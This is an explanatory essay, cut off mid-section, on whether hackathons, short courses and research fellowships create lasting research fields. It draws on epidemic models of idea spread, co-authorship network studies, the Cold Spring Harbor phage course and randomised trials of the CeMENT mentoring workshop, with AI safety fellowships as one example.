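# Do short research sprints and intensive courses build lasting research fields?

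## What short formats promise and what would count as lasting

Short research formats are events and programmes of a weekend to a few months in which people learn or practise the work of a research field outside any degree course. The main kinds are the hackathon, the short course and the mentored fellowship. Organisers run them for many reasons, including enjoyment, but in young fields they usually hope that a brief, intense start will lead some participants to keep working in the field, and that enough will do so for the field to sustain itself.

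### The formats

A hackathon, or research sprint, lasts from one day to about a week. Small teams build or investigate something and present it at the end. A typical event runs for 24 or 48 hours and draws between 20 and 100 people. Falk, Nolte and colleagues (2022), in *The Future of Hackathon Research and Practice*, trace the format to niche competitions of the early 2000s, where mostly junior developers wrote software for pizza and sometimes the prospect of a job. Scientists, companies, city governments and libraries have since adopted it. Organisers need a room, food, a good internet connection and perhaps some prizes. They need few experts. Nolte, Pe-Than and colleagues (2020), in *How to organize a hackathon*, suggest at least one mentor for every ten participants. The purpose may be a prototype, a new skill or a first meeting between people who share an interest. Falk and colleagues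 consider it acceptable, and sometimes desirable, for a team to produce nothing, because organisers want people to try work outside their expertise, so an abandoned project is not necessarily a failure.

A short course is intensive teaching that lasts from two days to about a month. A two-day workshop teaches one skill, such as how to analyse data in a programming language, to people who then go straight back to their own laboratories. It requires a room and two days of a teacher's time. A month-long summer school, such as the Complex Systems Summer School in Santa Fe, New Mexico, must also house and feed everyone and bring in lecturers. The extra money mostly pays for participants from different disciplines to spend enough time together to learn each other's vocabulary and start joint work.

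According to *An international consensus on effective, inclusive, and career-spanning short-format training* (Williams, Tractenberg and colleagues, 2023), workshops, boot camps and short courses are popular because they cost little, take little time and are easy for teachers to update. Their loose structure also has drawbacks. The teachers know the subject but often have little teaching experience, and some work unpaid. They can't assume that all participants have the same preparation. People who finish a workshop also usually have to work out what to take next on their own, whereas a degree lays out the sequence of courses.

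A mentored fellowship is a funded period of supervised research, usually lasting two to four months and sometimes extended. *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a typical version in which people new to the field, whether early in their careers or well established in another field, spend three months on a research project and get to know others who do such work. This format is far more expensive. MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI alignment with established researchers, offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing for summer 2027, plus free housing and food. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* listed $15,000 and $12,000 for the previous summer. The AI company Anthropic gives its fellows about $15,000 a month for computing alone. None of these sums includes the mentors' time, which may well be a fellowship's scarcest resource.

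### Why new fields start this way

Mature disciplines train newcomers through degrees, which require teachers, a syllabus that stays current for a few years, and enough students in one place to fill a class. New fields tend to lack all three.

Particle physicists can now easily find general courses on machine learning, but according to *Toward a Community Roadmap for High Energy Physics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they still often learn the skills particular to their field through self-study, informal mentoring or projects. The roadmap recommends eventually creating university minors and graduate specialisations. It also recommends intensive schools and coding boot camps for established researchers who want to change direction, and hackathons to attract students.

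A specialist who cannot leave a university post for a year can usually leave it for a week, and in that week can teach people from thirty universities that have no such specialist. A short course is also easier to keep up to date. Williams and colleagues report that the number of publications in the medical database PubMed that refer to machine learning rose from 1,487 in 2012 to 30,684 in 2022. A department that designed a degree in 2012 would have had to keep revising the syllabus over that decade, while a workshop teacher can rewrite the slides between sessions.

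Short formats also promise to connect people who live far apart. Someone drawn to a new field may be the only such person in their city. Pe-Than and Nolte (2018), in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events*, point out that hackathons give people access to collaborators they would otherwise struggle to reach. Nolte and colleagues apply this idea in one of their model timetables, for a three-day event meant to form a community around a new archive of software data. The organisers require the members of each team to come from different institutions.

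AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, depends unusually heavily on short formats. (Many practitioners prefer the broader name AI safety.) Degree programmes exist, but they are few and young. The University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023) presented its new doctoral programme as the only multidisciplinary one in the UK devoted solely to the safety of AI. The *International Programme on AI Evaluations*, which its organisers planned for February to May 2026, amounts to a quarter of a master's workload for one semester and is nearly all online. By contrast, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, describes fellowships as the default way for researchers to enter the field and forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete one in 2026. Employers also rely on fellowships. John Teichman of MATS, who interviewed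 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, describes organisations whose senior researchers have no time to train juniors. These organisations want to hire people whom a trusted colleague has already seen at work, and a fellowship gives senior researchers months to observe a candidate. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, calls the projects that fellowships offer "more like a bet than a menu", because senior people are betting on what the next researchers should learn. Yet *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that little information exists about what share of technical fellows go on to careers in the field.

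### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

When an organiser reports that an event "worked", the claim can mean several quite different things.

"Lasting" may mean any of four things. It may mean that a project continues, in which case any recorded work on it after the event counts, such as a new version of the software or a paper that grew out of the weekend's analysis. It may mean that people who met at the event still work together, possibly on something unrelated to what they did there. It may mean that a person is still working in the field years later, whatever became of the project and the teammates. Or it may mean that the field keeps producing work and has its own posts, training and funding to replace the people who leave.

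Nolte and colleagues similarly distinguish between the continuity of projects, connections and learning, and they warn that supporting one can harm another. A social evening helps people stay in touch but takes time away from building the prototype. Having team members do what they are already good at helps the prototype survive, but they would learn more from tasks they can't yet do. Some participants come for fun and may not want any of these outcomes. Pe-Than and Nolte also note that a project outside someone's normal work is hard to keep up once that work resumes.

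Unlike the other three, the fourth outcome cannot be achieved by participants' enthusiasm alone. It requires absorption, the ability of a field to give newcomers posts, supervisors and funding after their training. If a field has 300 researchers and 30 leave each year, it needs 30 replacements a year to stay the same size, and somebody has to teach and pay them. If one donor funds all the training and every post runs on a three-year grant, the field can grow for a decade and still shrink to nothing when the donor loses interest. Even a well-funded field can fail if the people who stay never teach anybody. Teichman's report for MATS addresses this with the aim of developing people who can work with growing independence and "eventually mentor others".

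An invented case shows how much the four can differ. Forty people spend a weekend on software that identifies insects from recordings of their wingbeats, at a time when nobody does this for a living. One team writes a decent program, and a museum curator who was not at the event finds it online and maintains it for the next ten years. The four people who wrote it never work together again. They and the other participants go back to their jobs in banks and hospitals, and no university ever creates a post or a course in the subject. A researcher who examined code records would rate this event a great success, while one who followed careers would find no effect. If instead the program were abandoned by Monday, but one participant kept working on the problem, took a doctorate on it, founded a laboratory and trained students who founded others, the researcher examining code records would see a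 failure, even though the event may have helped to start a field.

### How many would have come anyway?

Even when it is clear what counts as success, the number of successes alone does not measure what a programme achieved. For example, a hypothetical fellowship admits 100 people and sends them all a questionnaire three years later. Fifty answer, and 40 of them work in the field. The organisers announce that 80% of their alumni have stayed, but that figure leaves out the 50 who did not answer.

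The response rate, the share of all alumni who answered the survey, is 50%. The true number of stayers could be as low as 40, if everyone who didn't answer has left the field, or as high as 90, if none of them has. People who have left have less reason to fill in the form. If we assume that 10 of the 50 who didn't answer are still in the field, there are 50 stayers out of 100 alumni.

Some of those 50 would have entered the field and stayed without the programme. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened to participants and what would have happened to the same people without the programme. If 35 of the 100 would have entered and stayed anyway, the programme added 15. Nobody can observe the 35, because the same person can't both attend a fellowship and not attend it.

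An evaluator might therefore look at 100 rejected applicants instead, and find that 10 of them work in the field. The gap between 50 and 10 looks like an effect of 40 people. But the organisers picked the applicants who seemed ablest and keenest, and such people would have done better than the rejected ones with no programme at all. This is a selection effect: a difference in outcomes that arises because a programme admits or attracts people who would have done well anyway. In this example the gap splits as follows:

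50 − 10 = (50 − 35) + (35 − 10)

The first bracket is the counterfactual effect (15 people). The second is the selection effect (25 people), which accounts for most of what the evaluator saw.

Adding 15 researchers might still be an excellent use of money, but the price looks rather different. At $43,200 a fellow, which is the stipend and computing budget in the MATS offer for 2027, a cohort of 100 costs $4.32 million. Divide by the 80 stayers whom the organisers' announcement implies and each costs $54,000. Divide by the 15 whom the programme added and each costs $288,000. (The retention figures are invented and are not those of MATS.)

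Selection is probably strong in practice. Many technical fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. Williams and colleagues also say that some learners will probably benefit from a course however good or bad the teaching is.

The best remedy for selection is a lottery. If organisers choose at random among the applicants they consider qualified, the winners and losers will be alike on average, and a later gap between them estimates the counterfactual effect. Few organisers like to do this. The next best approach is to compare applicants just above the admission line with those just below it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* observes that reviewers at popular fellowships have very little time for each application, and that even the best assessments correlate only moderately with later performance. Admission near the line is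 therefore partly luck. Researchers can also compare trained and untrained people who looked similar at the start, but this corrects only for the differences they measured, and keenness is hard to measure.

None of these designs addresses survey nonresponse. If half the losers of a lottery ignore the follow-up survey, the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison. Public records such as code repositories and publication databases do better because they don't depend on anyone's reply, but they also have gaps. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* traces alumni through LinkedIn, so it covers only those who listed their fellowship there. Surveys remain the easiest way to ask people what they would have done otherwise, as long as the answers are treated as guesses. Much of the existing evidence is similarly subjective. Falk and colleagues note that most work on the immediate outputs of hackathons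 relies on the perceptions of participants or observers.

A lottery cannot test whether short courses make a whole field last, because nobody can run bioinformatics twice, once with the courses and once without. The evidence has to come from the history of who taught whom, who paid for the posts, and what happened when the founders retired. Selection bias can also affect this evidence, since organisers may well start summer schools in fields that were about to grow anyway.

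Even a good experiment on individuals can mislead about the field. Suppose the 15 extra researchers in the example came from a properly run lottery, but the field had a fixed number of posts because it had a fixed number of supervisors. The 15 would then have taken jobs that other people, perhaps including some who lost the lottery, would otherwise have filled. The experiment would show a gain of at least 15 researchers, while the field would have the same number as before, though possibly better ones. To detect this, an evaluator has to count posts as well as people.

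## Theories of how fields grow, and the phage course as a test case

The future size of a field depends on how many people enter it, how long they stay and how many others they bring in. Epidemiologists have long had equations for this kind of process, and since the 1960s a few researchers have applied them to scientific ideas. The comparison is useful because it separates exposure to an idea, which a short course can clearly provide, from the years of training and employment that have to follow.

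### Ideas that spread like infections

The best-documented case is Feynman diagrams, the line drawings physicists have used since the late 1940s to organise calculations about particles. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) went page by page through the leading physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, counted the authors who used the diagrams, and fitted several epidemic models to the counts. Their preferred model sorted physicists into those susceptible to the idea, those learning it, those using it in print, and sceptics who put others off.

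The history behind the counts is at least as informative as the fits. Across all three countries, the paper reports only one known case in which a few physicists learned the diagrams well enough from articles or textbooks alone. More than 80% of the early adopters were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and older physicists mostly did not retrain. Soviet physicists adopted the diagrams at a rate comparable to that in the other two countries only after 1955, when they and the Americans began to meet for long visits. Adoption was most effective in Japan, where the university system grew tenfold from 1949 and young physicists could set up their own groups. Personal contact clearly matters, which is encouraging for summer schools, but nearly every adopter had repeated contact with other users before publishing, and a summer school provides contact only for a short time.

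Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, applied a simpler model to six fields. It divides the people who might work in a field into four groups. S is the number of susceptible people, who could take up the subject but have not yet met it. E is the number of exposed people, who have met it and are in training. I is the number of "infected" people, who publish on the subject and can pass it on, and R is the number of "recovered" people, who have stopped. N is the sum of the four. The groups change over time, t, as follows:

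dS/dt = ΛN − βSI/N

dE/dt = βSI/N − κE − ρEI/N

dI/dt = κE + ρEI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

Λ is the recruitment rate, at which new susceptible people, such as graduate students, arrive. For three of the fields, a fixed number of arrivals a year fitted better than a fixed proportion of N. The contact rate, β, is the number of people a year whom one active researcher would draw into training if everybody were susceptible. Only a share S/N are, so the I active researchers together draw in βSI/N people a year. κ is the rate at which trainees start to publish, so 1/κ is the average length of training. ρ accounts for trainees who start publishing sooner because they keep meeting active researchers. γ is the departure rate, so 1/γ is the average time someone remains active.

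The most important quantity is R₀ = β/γ, the average number of people one active researcher brings in before leaving, assuming nearly everyone else is still susceptible. The idea spreads if R₀ is above 1, but if it is below 1, each generation of researchers is smaller than the last.

| Field | Contact rate β (per year) | Training time 1/κ (years) | Departure rate γ (per year) | Active time 1/γ (years) | R₀ |
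|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 13.41 | 5.0 | 0.21 | 4.8 | 64 |
| Cosmic strings | 4.45 | 4.0 | 1.73 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.69 | 4.5 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| H5N1 bird flu | 1.47 | 1.4 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 0.99 | 2.0 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| Quantum computing | 3.78 | 2.4 | 1.18 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Quantum computing researchers recruited others to their field almost four times as fast as carbon nanotube researchers did. But each nanotube researcher eventually recruited three times as many people, because nanotube researchers stayed active for about ten years and quantum computing researchers for about ten months. Organisers of short events mainly try to raise the recruitment rate, β, but a field can do very well with an ordinary β if people stay.

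Even the shortest training time, for bird flu, is about 73 weeks, so a one-week school covers less than 2% of it. But a course may be enough for people who already have most of the skills. The nanotube model started with about 500 people in the exposed group because many scientists had been working on closely related forms of carbon and were nearly ready to contribute. Contact rates were highest in the two purely theoretical fields, inflation and cosmic strings. Bettencourt and colleagues suggest that this is because pencil-and-paper techniques are easier to learn than running a laboratory. If so, short courses should work best for subjects that need little equipment.

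These estimates are less reliable than their precision suggests. The training and departure rates come from fitting a model to a curve of how many authors had ever published in the field, not from following researchers' careers, and the model has up to nine adjustable quantities. Its fit for inflation depends only weakly on the contact rate, so the R₀ of 64 means little. The estimates of ρ are also odd. They are close to zero for four of the six fields, which suggests that repeated contact during training made no difference, but the much more detailed records on Feynman diagrams indicate that it made a large one. However, the general lesson about staying power doesn't depend on any of these numbers and can be shown with simple arithmetic.

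### One event in numbers

Suppose that an event brings 100 people into a field that had none. Each year 30% of those present leave, and those present recruit newcomers equal to 10% of their number. The field then shrinks by a fifth every year:

100 → 80 → 64 → 51 → 41 → 33

After five years about 33 people remain, some of whom never attended the event. If the event is the same but those in the field recruit 35% a year instead, the field grows by 5% a year and has about 128 people after five years.

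R₀ gives the same answer. With 30% leaving each year, a person stays for 3.3 years on average and so recruits 0.33 people in the first case and 1.17 in the second. *Population modeling* and related work add many refinements. For instance, the models in *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (2012) also let scientists move from one field to another. But with constant rates and no such movement, those models reduce to the exponential growth or decline in this example.

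Organisers in the first case could repeat the event every year. The field would then level off at 500 people, because at that size 150 leave each year, 50 recruits replace some of them, and the event supplies the other 100. In general the plateau is

yearly intake ÷ (departure rate − recruitment rate) = 100 ÷ (0.30 − 0.10) = 500

A field of 500 looks healthy, but it depends entirely on the event. If the funder withdraws, 164 people remain five years later.

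Suppose the organisers have money for one improvement. They can double the event to 200 people a year or reduce departures from 30% to 20%, perhaps by paying for posts. Either would raise the plateau to 1,000. If all the events then stopped, the field that had doubled its event would have 328 people after five years, and the field that had reduced departures would have 590. An organiser who reports only attendance would favour doubling the event.

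So whether a single event has a lasting effect depends on retention and recruitment. If each person more than replaces themselves, one event can start growth that continues without further help. Otherwise, the event's effect fades at the same rate regardless of its size.

A field's size affects its chance of survival, because a small group can die out through bad luck even when conditions favour growth. One member might fall ill and another might take a job elsewhere. If departures and arrivals happen at random at yearly rates of 0.30 and 0.35, the chance that a field of n people eventually disappears is (0.30 ÷ 0.35)ⁿ, a standard result for such processes. That chance is 86% for one researcher, 21% for ten and negligible for 100. A single well-timed event might therefore rescue a promising field with only a handful of members. The calculation assumes that posts are available for everybody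 who wants to stay, which is unrealistic in a young field.

### When separate groups join up

Counts of people don't show whether they work together. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, examined this in eight fields, the six above plus string theory and cold fusion. They drew each field as a network, with authors as points and lines joining any two who had written a paper together. Early on, a field consists of many small, unconnected clusters. In seven of the eight fields, the clusters later merged into a "giant component", in which chains of co-authors linked most of the field's authors.

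Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, a report on the same research for the US Department of Energy, describe the process with a simple rule:

number of links = A × (number of authors)^α

A is a constant for each field. If α is 1, the average number of links per author stays the same as the field grows. If α is above 1, the network becomes denser. For cosmological inflation α was 1.38, so the number of links per author rose by 30% each time the number of authors doubled. For bird flu α was 1.05, and the rise was under 4%.

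Cold fusion was the field that failed. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, but other laboratories could not reliably reproduce the result. The subject attracted many researchers, and the study's database holds 871 publications on it by 1,637 authors. But the field's α was 0.99, and no giant component ever formed. Researchers stayed in small groups that pursued separate and often incompatible lines of research.

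Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that policies which increase contact between scientists may speed up discovery, but they explain the merging mainly by shared concepts and techniques that work, which let researchers collaborate widely. Quantum computing grew a little before 1994 without becoming denser. That changed after theorists found algorithms that would make a quantum computer worth having. Cold fusion researchers have held international conferences since 1990, and these did not produce a result that everyone could build on. One failed field among eight is weak evidence, but it suggests that meetings alone are not enough.

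Bettencourt and Kaiser also offer a more mundane explanation for the links. Postdoctoral researchers move to a new institution every few years and write papers at each one, which ties distant groups together. Biomedical postdocs, they note, stay in each post about a third longer than those in physics, and the biomedical networks became denser more slowly. They call this explanation preliminary. If they are right, people in jobs that last for years do much of the connecting within a field, and few short events can reproduce that.

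A follow-up study, Bettencourt and Kaiser's *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), offers a better case for short events. It found that around the time a field joins up, its network looks like a string of tight cliques, each only weakly linked to the next. At that stage, one new collaboration between two cliques could connect dozens of people, and a week at a summer school might well produce one. The right moment is hard to spot, though, because the nine fields in the study joined up at sizes ranging from 18 authors for bird flu to 6,285 for sustainability science.

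*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (Citron and Way, 2018) examined this pattern across 189,000 physics papers, which a computer sorted into 50 topics by the wording of their titles and abstracts. The networks of 22 topics went through the whole process. Another 17 formed a large but loosely connected component, nine formed none, and the paper does not explain the other two. Some experimental topics that had fallen short did join up when Citron and Way used a database with better coverage, and they caution that a field without a giant component may still be well established.

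Citron and Way's most troubling result concerns the assumption, made in all the earlier work, that a link between two authors lasts forever. When they deleted links that co-authors had not renewed within two or five years, the giant component formed much more slowly in some topics and not at all in others. Quantum computing held together well with five-year links because its researchers kept writing with one another. This matters for anyone who uses such networks to judge events, because under the usual rule two strangers who write one paper after a hackathon and never speak again connect their laboratories permanently.

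### Stages and movements

Sociologists have paid more attention to what has to happen between first contact and a secure profession. The account most relevant to short courses is Mullins's *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972). According to the summary in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012), Mullins distinguished four stages by how people work together.

1. In a paradigm group, a few established scientists have come to see a problem in the same new way. They may not know each other.
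2. In a network, pairs and trios keep in regular touch and begin to recruit. Nothing further happens without a research success.
3. In a cluster, typically at least three researchers with doctorates and some students gather at one or a few institutions. They think of themselves as a group, and outsiders often have a name for them.
4. In a specialty, institutions define certain posts as belonging to the subject, and there is a regular way to train and recruit people to fill them.

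A short course can plausibly turn a paradigm group into a network by introducing people who share an interest and have never met, but it does much less for the later steps. A cluster needs colleagues who see each other every week and students who stay for years. A specialty needs absorption, meaning posts that continue after the people who first filled them lose interest. Mullins also thought that a group needs an intellectual programme, an organiser, a place to train students and money, and that most groups fail to influence the course of science. Harvey fairly complains that Mullins supported the general model with only a few unsystematic examples and never analysed how money and posts get distributed, which is most of the problem for a young field.

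Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, put more weight on conflict. They treat a new field as something like a political movement, whose members pursue a programme that others in their profession resist. Such a movement is more likely to begin when prominent researchers are dissatisfied with their discipline's direction. It is more likely to succeed if its members can get jobs, money and prestige, have places to meet and recruit, and can present their ideas in terms that matter to their colleagues. Workshops and summer schools are obvious places to meet, so a course meets one of these conditions, but on this theory even an excellent course would achieve little in a field with no jobs.

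Neither theory gives rates that anyone could check, and both are flexible enough to fit many histories after the fact. They are still useful as lists of rival explanations when someone credits a course with creating a field.

### The phage course

People make that claim most often about the phage course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island, New York. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. They multiply within an hour and are cheap to keep, which makes them convenient for studying heredity. In 1945 Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, organised a summer course on how to experiment with them. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993) record that it ran for 26 years in a row and that Delbrück was the principal instructor for the first three. The organisers intended it for biochemists and physicists as well as biologists.

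Mark Adams later took over the organisation and teaching. Karl Gordon Lark took the course in that period, aged eighteen. In an oral history, Lark (2015) recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard, who had also moved into biology, advised him to spend the summer on either the phage course or another course in California. The laboratory had no fellowships, and Adams offered Lark work washing dishes. The story shows how a course could draw in somebody young and short of money. It also illustrates a selection effect, since a teenager whom Szilard had already picked out might well have become a biologist without three years of persuasion or a three-week phage course.

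Admirers of the course make large claims for it. Maloy's *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* calls it and its successors a catalyst for innovation in three disciplines. Johnston's *Celebrating 60 years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course* (2005) describes it as instrumental in shaping molecular biology. *Blue Skies and Bench Space* makes the boldest claim, tracing virtually all American "bloodlines" in molecular biology to Delbrück, Salvador Luria or Alfred Hershey, the three phage researchers who shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

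Even if the academic genealogies are accurate, they are weak evidence for the course. They usually link supervisors to students, so they mostly reflect years spent in a supervisor's laboratory. All three men were also working on phages before the course existed, and Delbrück had started in 1938.

Phage research also received money meant for fighting polio and cancer. Phages are viruses, and American charities funded virus research generously because they wanted to defeat those diseases (Creager 2010, *The paradox of the phage group*). Delbrück's first phage work was part of a project on the role of viruses in cancer. After he returned to the California Institute of Technology in 1946, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity, supported his research. In 1952 James Watson lost his fellowship because he had left Copenhagen for Cambridge. The same charity gave him another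 at Delbrück's urging, and within a year he and Francis Crick had worked out the structure of DNA. If a single intervention is to be credited with the growth of molecular biology, there is a decent case for that fellowship.

Cold Spring Harbor offered more than a summer course. Milislav Demerec, its director from 1941 to 1960, switched from studying fruit flies to bacteria and phages and backed the course from the beginning. Hershey got a permanent post there in 1950, in the Carnegie Institution's genetics department. Cold Spring Harbor also held an annual symposium, and 272 scientists crowded into the new lecture hall for the 1953 meeting on viruses (Cobb 2013). According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's annual report for 1969, the symposium was in many years effectively the professional meeting of molecular biologists. Those who missed it could attend the phage meeting or lecture to one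 of the courses.

The phage story fits Mullins's stages closely, but it can't confirm his theory because he developed the model from this group. The founders were the paradigm group, the course and the meetings built a network, and laboratories such as Delbrück's provided the clusters. Frickel and Gross's theory did not originate there, so its fit is more informative. The movement had the respected founders, charitable money, permanent posts and yearly summer meeting place that their theory calls for. But it had all of them at once, so this one history can't show which of them it needed.

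The course probably deserves considerable credit for teaching people from several disciplines the same techniques and experimental organism every year for 26 years, starting when few universities could have taught either. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, it was a yearly intake into a field where people could find posts and train others. Anyone who wants to imitate it should probably plan for a similarly long run and for permanent posts, as well as for a summer course.

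### The courses nobody writes about

Courses also get too much credit because of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted. If 40 new fields start with a summer course and 40 start without one, and four in each group survive, the courses made no difference. But only the four courses whose fields survived will have anniversary symposia and alumni memoirs, so a reader who relies on these sources will find four courses, each followed by a thriving field.

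Early growth does not reveal which fields will last. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, tracked the literature on polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out to be ordinary water with impurities. Annual publications rose from 20 in 1968 to 55 in 1969 and 132 in 1970, then fell to five by 1974 and stopped. Cold fusion went from 320 publications in 1990 to 20 in 2001. Both subjects very quickly attracted researchers from several disciplines, which is what the organiser of a new summer school hopes to see.

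The remedy is to choose fields before knowing how they turned out, and to count the failures. Linköping University's project *The origins of new disciplines in biology* follows 22 research areas over nearly two centuries, starting from the observation that there are always more good ideas than resources to pursue them. A comparable list of summer schools would have to include those whose subjects no longer exist. Without such a list, even careful histories of bioinformatics and complexity science can show how courses helped surviving fields, but not how often similar courses failed.

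## Experiments on short meetings: effects on careers and collaborations

Experiments avoid the survivorship bias in histories of successful courses, but they are rare. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors?* (Blau, Currie and colleagues, 2010) reported interim results from a randomised trial of a mentoring programme. The researchers knew of no other such trial in academia at the time.

### A two-day workshop for economists

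CeMENT is a two-day workshop that a committee of the American Economic Association set up for women in junior research posts. Women in economics were less likely than men to get tenure (a permanent academic post), and the committee suspected that a lack of mentors and contacts was part of the reason. Each participant circulates a paper or grant proposal beforehand. At the workshop, groups of four or five participants from the same research area meet one or two senior women and spend about an hour on each participant's work. Between these sessions, panels of the senior women discuss publishing, grants, teaching, the tenure process and work-life balance.

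More women applied than the workshop could take, so from 2004 to 2014 the organisers drew lots among suitable applicants within each research area. Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, checked the career positions of six cohorts in autumn 2018, four to fourteen years after the draw. Their sample has 202 women who won a place and 163 who did not. Using CVs, university websites and publication databases, they located all but seven of the 365, which an alumni survey could hardly have matched. They assumed that the missing seven had left the tenure track.

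Of the 163 applicants who lost the lottery, 42 applied again and 28 of those eventually attended. Counting those 28 as participants would move some of the most persistent losers into the treated group, while dropping them would leave too few persistent people in the comparison group. Either choice would bring back the selection effect that the lottery removed.

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this by comparing all the winners with all the losers, whatever they did later. That comparison is fair, but it understates what attending does, because 17% of the losers attended too. Ginther and colleagues therefore use the lottery result as an instrument, which means something that changes who attends and affects careers in no other way. In its simplest form the calculation is

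effect of attending = (winners' average outcome − losers' average outcome) ÷ (winners' attendance rate − losers' attendance rate)

If every winner attended, the divisor is 1 − 0.17 = 0.83, so a gap of about 9 percentage points between winners and losers becomes an effect of 11 points. This estimate would be wrong if losing the draw harmed people's careers, for example by discouraging them, but the organisers openly explained rejections as bad luck, so being rejected probably did little harm. The result applies only to women whose attendance depended on the draw, not to those who would have reapplied until they got in.

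The table gives the estimates. A result passes the 5% threshold if chance alone would produce one at least that large in less than 5% of cases.

| Outcome | Sample average | Effect of attending | Strictest threshold passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | 74.0% | +11.0 points | 5% |
| Tenured or tenure-track job, top-100 department | 28.2% | +15.9 points | 1% |
| Tenure anywhere | 55.1% | −5.3 points | none |
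| Tenure, top-30 department | 8.8% | +6.9 points | 10% |
| Tenure, top-50 department | 12.6% | +9.3 points | 5% |
| Tenure, top-100 department | 18.6% | +6.2 points | none |
| Tenure, top-200 department | 27.7% | +4.0 points | none |
| Tenure, unranked department | 18.6% | −12.0 points | 5% |
| Non-academic job | 23.3% | −9.5 points | 10% |
| Publications before tenure | 7.3 | +1.6 | 5% |
| – in the top five journals | 0.32 | +0.22 | 5% |
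| – in second-tier journals | 2.36 | +0.46 | none |
| – in third-tier journals | 4.67 | +0.92 | 10% |
| Federal research grants before tenure | 0.27 | +0.15 | none |

The workshop seems to have changed where women got tenure more than how many got it. Tenure rose at top-50 departments and fell at unranked ones. Since overall tenure did not rise, the 11-point gain in the first row, which includes everyone with tenure, must come entirely from women who were on the tenure track in 2018 but had not yet been promoted. Some of them presumably still faced a tenure decision.

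Several of these results are fragile. Ginther and colleagues describe the increase in grants as significant, but their estimate is not significant even at the 10% level. When they leave out the last cohort, many of whom had not had time to get tenure, the effect on tenured and tenure-track jobs is significant only at the 10% level, and the effect on non-academic jobs is not significant even at that level. They also registered the trial after it had started, so they had not committed to these outcomes in advance. If the workshop had no effect, one or two of the fourteen outcomes would still have been significant at the 10% level on average. Nine were, which is hard to attribute to chance, even though many of the outcomes overlap.

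A more specific concern is that the draw, by chance, favoured women who already worked at leading departments. Blau and colleagues report that every applicant from a top-ten department won a place in 2006. Across the first three cohorts, 13.5% of the winners already worked at such a department, compared with 5.5% of the losers. The 2020 estimates adjust for cohort and years since the doctorate, but not for where a woman worked when she applied. Some of the apparent effect on tenure at leading departments may therefore reflect this initial difference. This is less of a concern for the effect on publications. In the 2004 cohort, the earlier records of winners and losers did not differ significantly, but the winners had 1.1 more publications than the losers after one year, 2.0 more after three and 3.0 more after five. Only the five-year difference is significant at the 5% level, but a growing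 gap is what one would expect if the workshop changed how people worked.

An evaluation of a short event can give different results depending on when it is done. Participants rated the workshop 6.63 out of 7 as they left, but a follow-up after one year would have found almost no clear benefit, and the tenure results took a decade or more to collect.

### More co-authors, but not from the workshop

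Ginther and colleagues know of many women who stayed in touch for years with people they met at CeMENT, which suggests that the workshop may have worked by creating research teams. Ginther and Na (2021) tested this in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* with a larger sample of 512 women from eight cohorts, again using the lottery as the instrument. Attending gave a woman three more co-authors before tenure, where the average was about six.

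Hardly any of the extra co-authors came from the CeMENT workshop itself. Among 3,161 publications, Ginther and Na found 20 that participants had written with a mentor from the workshop or another member of their cohort. Two women who worked with others in their cohort accounted for eight of the 20. Excluding these 20 papers barely changes the estimate of three extra co-authors.

CeMENT thus led to very little joint work between people who met there, but it probably helped participants' careers a good deal. An evaluator who counted only the papers that participants wrote together would have missed almost all of this effect.

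It is less clear how the workshop produced these effects. Ginther and Na suggest that it gave women information and advice that helped them find collaborators elsewhere. When they adjust for the number of co-authors, the effect on publications falls from 1.6 to 0.6 and is significant only at the 10% level, which is consistent with that explanation. But people who write more papers also gain more co-authors, so the adjustment can't show which came first. The effect on papers in the top five journals does not shrink after the adjustment, which suggests that good advice about where and how to publish also helped, apart from any new co-authors.

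### Ninety minutes in the same room

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) used a lottery to decide who met whom, whereas CeMENT used one to decide who attended. Harvard's medical research community was offering up to $800,000 in grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants first had to attend one of three evening symposia in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about thirty to forty people. For 45 minutes half of each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked round, and then they swapped. Everyone later received a booklet with all the posters and contact details, so people in different rooms could still find one another.

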